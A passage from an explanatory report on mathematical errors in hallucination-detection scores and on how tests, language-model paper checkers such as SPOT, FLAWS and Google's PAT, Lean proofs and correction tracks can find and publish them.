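| Entropy of the counts | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Probability weights, repeats counted | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The count-based estimate approaches 0.50, while the 2023 formula moves away from it and the last formula settles at less than half of it.

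A badly chosen test can miss the error. With samples of two answers, the 2023 formula averages exactly 0.50, because the answers either share a group or are in separate groups, and in both cases weighting groups equally is the same as weighting answers equally. Length normalization also gives the right entropy if all the toy model's answers are equally long and equally likely, so the test needs answers of different lengths, including a long one that the model rarely writes.

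### Which test catches which error

A blank cell means that the method passes the test or that the test does not apply.

| Case | Sum | Shift | Toy model | Code | Control experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, if a program subtracts raw probabilities | Yes | | | Yes | |
| DoLa | | | | Yes | |
| **Visual contrastive decoding** | | | | | **Needed** |
| Semantic entropy, 2023 formula | | | Yes | | |
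| Length normalization inside an entropy | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Token-level detectors | Yes | | Yes | If the printed formula covers the whole vocabulary | |
| Raw logits | | Yes | | | |

The code test misses the error in the 2023 semantic entropy program because the paper contains the same error. Visual contrastive decoding passes every test, so checking it requires a sham version that keeps the method's overall effect but removes the information it supposedly uses. Bendre and colleagues' constant shift is one example.

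### Language models as checkers

Someone still has to suspect a formula before testing it, and language models can now do much of the reading needed to find suspect formulas. Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and tested ten models on it. The best model, o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of its flags matched a listed error. It did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6 percent of the errors in four attempts.

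To build FLAWS, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models insert errors into papers accepted by ICML, a machine learning conference, which gave 713 pairs of papers and errors. Each error invalidated a central claim of the paper. GPT-5 located 39.1 percent of the errors when allowed ten guesses at the faulty passage, compared with 35.2 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, 23.4 percent for Grok 4, 21.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

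Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues reported better results from a checker with several stages in *To Err Is Human* (December 2025). GPT-5 first looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each one, discards false alarms and marks mistakes that might change a result. Other steps sort the mistakes by type and suggest corrections. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

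The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer papers do not fully explain the increase. Mathematical mistakes made up 54 percent of all flagged mistakes.

To measure precision, the researchers themselves reviewed all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. If that rate holds for every year, the NeurIPS figures correspond to about 3.2 and 4.9 real mistakes per paper, plus any the checker missed. But each of the 60 papers had at least one flag marked as potentially serious, so precision may differ in other papers. In a separate test, the checker found 60 percent of 90 planted errors. Some false alarms came from unusual notation and others from misread files, including one in which the text conversion dropped a square root.

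Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but some resemble the errors in hallucination scores. One paper swapped the order of a logarithm and an integral, although the log of an average is not the average of the logs. Another used a ratio between two distributions, but this ratio does not exist when one of the distributions puts all its probability on a single point. That error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

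### Where automated checking stood in late 2026

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into segments, gives the difficult ones more computation, and combines the resulting reviews into one report. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of PAT on 29 mathematical errors from SPOT. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16, and PAT with the same model found 26. These results can't be compared directly with o3's 21.1 percent, because that figure covers every type of error in SPOT and comes from stricter grading. They don't include a false-alarm rate.

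PAT has also found errors in new papers. Authors could use it before submitting to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, or to ICML. In later surveys, 11.6 percent of STOC respondents and 35.4 percent of ICML respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps in their theory. Only 55.8 percent at STOC and 64.8 percent at ICML described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Reports of the ICML survey disagree on how many authors found the tool very or mostly helpful. The PAT paper reports 90.7 percent, while *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 73.3 percent.

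Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) announced the same service for NeurIPS in April in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. ICLR followed in September with a version based on stronger models. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, explains that only authors see the feedback and warns that the tool can flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

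Other pilots bring AI into the review itself. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, organizers randomly assign volunteers to review papers without AI or with one of two kinds of AI assistance, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes two more pilots. TMLR announced a pilot of advisory AI reviews of soundness, and the AAAI conference gave 22,977 papers an additional AI review. Of the AAAI reviewers and chairs who responded to a survey, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

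A checker that reads only the paper cannot find an error like DoLa's, which is in the code. In SciCoQA, a test cited by Udell, the best system found 46.7 percent of 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code. In Udell's own audits, AI agents rebuild a paper's experiments from its text and compare the results with the released program. Audits of 50 optimization papers took about 40 minutes each and produced 1,105 candidate findings in total. Experts had not judged these findings by August 2026, so some may not be errors.

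Some of those findings come from the same kinds of test as the four above. One program advertised as finding an exact minimum returned 3, but listing every possibility showed that the minimum was 2. In another paper, the proof used straight-line distance while the code summed absolute differences, and a value predicted to decrease increased instead.

A checker costs little to run, but verifying its findings takes a lot of work. Bianchi and colleagues put the cost of theirs at less than $0.50 per paper. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS received 29,703 main-track submissions in 2026, so checking all of them would cost less than $15,000. At 5.9 flags per paper, people would then have about 175,000 flags to review. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because several journals in Udell's survey prohibit reviewers from giving unpublished manuscripts to AI systems.

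Jessica Hullman (2026) warns in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that any automated check that affects decisions also changes what authors do. With the four tests, for example, an author could recentre the logits to pass the shift test and still claim, without evidence, that the score measures knowledge. Passing a test should therefore not count as evidence that the score works, although failing one is still a reason to question the formula.

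### What a machine-checked proof would add

The toy-model test can show that a formula is wrong, but passing it on a few distributions does not prove that the formula is right for all of them. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a proof that covers all of them. Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and a small program checks every step.

For example, a researcher could prove in Lean that for any finite distribution p over meanings and any number n of sampled answers,

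average of −(1/n) Σ log p(c_i) = H(p),

where c_i is the meaning of the i-th answer. The proof is short, because each answer contributes the entropy H(p) on average. The same statement about the 2023 formula has no proof, since samples of three answers already contradict it. An attempt would have failed where the formula divides by K, the number of groups found, because K changes from sample to sample and cannot move outside the average. The formal statement would also have had to include the assumption that the program knows each p(c) exactly.

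AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) recommends them for suitable machine learning theory, especially self-contained results about toy models, and includes Lean versions of two of its own theorems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that produced machine-checked proofs for seven research papers and found a gap in a proof published at STOC.

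Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts compared 494 formalized items from 20 optimization papers with the originals and found 473 faithful. The other 21 passed Lean's checks but misstated the originals. A common danger is an extra assumption that makes a theorem easier to prove. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) addresses this with an audit that compares the assumptions in the formal version with those in the source. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, explains what a successful check of five statistical formalizations does and does not certify.

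Proving a theorem also doesn't show that a separate program is correct. Someone could prove in Lean that the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, and Hugging Face's DoLa code would still return 6.2 for the example given earlier. Researchers can instead prove that the program is correct. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) did this for Certigrad, a machine learning system written in Lean. But for a score written in Python with PyTorch, the code test is far less work.

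### Who would publish the corrections

Finding an error helps later researchers only if they hear about it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest machine learning conferences have no regular way to attach a correction to a published paper. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own peer review, a link from each accepted critique to the paper it concerns, and a chance for the original authors to respond.

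One example from Schaeffer and colleagues is a formula for a KL divergence. In "best-of-n" sampling, a program draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model rates highest. A 2020 paper from OpenAI gave the divergence between the resulting distribution and the original one as log n − (n − 1)/n. Later work used this formula before other researchers showed that it is only an upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no study that has rechecked the earlier results with the correct value.

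The toy-model test also exposes this error. With two equally likely answers and n = 2, the program keeps the better answer three quarters of the time. The true divergence is therefore 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 = 0.13, but the formula gives 0.19.

A new track would need reviewers when conferences already have too few. It could also encourage petty or hostile submissions, and critiques can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. They would therefore require critiques to be rigorous, constructive and important, and would reject complaints about minor details. They answer the objection that main conference tracks already accept major refutations by saying that reviewers are often indifferent to such work.

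A paper on the semantic entropy estimator, which many researchers have used, would probably meet their standard. A paper on two swapped arguments in one implementation of DoLa might not, at least until somebody shows that correcting them changes the results. A software fix and a short public notice suit errors of that size better than a conference paper.

The closest existing track is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*), now an official part of NeurIPS, which opens on December 6, 2026. It welcomes failed reproductions, but TMLR must accept each paper first. The track suits a study that reruns experiments with a corrected formula better than a one-page proof that the formula is wrong.

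TMLR also has a simpler procedure for correcting its papers. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, authors describe significant changes in a section called "Post-Publication Changes" at the end of the paper. The editors post a public comment about the change, and all earlier versions remain visible. The editors can also retract a paper for an honest error that makes its findings unreliable. If ICLR, which published the 2023 semantic entropy paper, had a similar rule, readers who looked up the formula could find the correction in the same place.
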